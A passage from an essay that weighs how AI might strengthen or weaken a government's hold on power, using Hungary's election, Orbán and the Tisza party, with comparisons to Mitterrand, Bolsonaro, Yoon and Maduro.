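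AI could probably help a government most against insiders. Szabó could expose the operation against Tisza because he had worked in the police. If software had done the spying, fewer people would have known about it. A system that watched officials' messages and movements might also have identified Magyar as a likely defector before he left. But Orbán's government knew for two years that Magyar was dangerous and still let him campaign, so better information would have helped only if the government had been willing to arrest him.

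A government that controlled people's AI assistants could reach rural voters every day, while the opposition might visit their villages once a year, so its campaigning there may be harder to counter. But many Hungarian villagers voted against the government after years of listening to government radio, perhaps because no broadcast could hide rising prices or bad hospitals. More persuasive propaganda would also have trouble hiding such problems.

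AI might remove some of that discontent by making the country richer. A government with large revenues from AI could raise pensions before every election, and voters might then overlook its corruption. The government could also ignore a threat to withhold EU funds. However, a country as small as Hungary would probably have to buy its AI from abroad, and the supplying countries could threaten to cut off access.

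Better forecasting could have prompted Orbán to change his electoral system before it helped his opponents. Independent pollsters predicted Tisza's lead, but Fidesz politicians ridiculed them. If they had believed the forecasts, they could have switched to proportional representation and at least denied Tisza its two-thirds majority. François Mitterrand's government in France used only opinion polls when it made a similar change before the 1986 election, which it expected to lose. Orbán had polls too, so his main problem was that he refused to believe them.

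An honest count might survive AI better than the other conditions. A government could forge convincing tally sheets, but it would struggle to replace thousands of signed copies that opposition volunteers already held. The volunteers could also use AI to read photographs of the sheets and add up the votes within hours. This protection would disappear if a government moved all voting to a central computer system that outsiders could not inspect.

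Obedience to the result is the most vulnerable condition. When Brazil's army and air force commanders refused to help Bolsonaro, he had no other army to turn to. Some South Korean officers similarly resisted Yoon. Maduro's soldiers stayed loyal after he apparently lost by 37 points, but he had to keep their commanders rich and watch them constantly. A ruler with reliable robot soldiers could ignore such a defeat without doing either.
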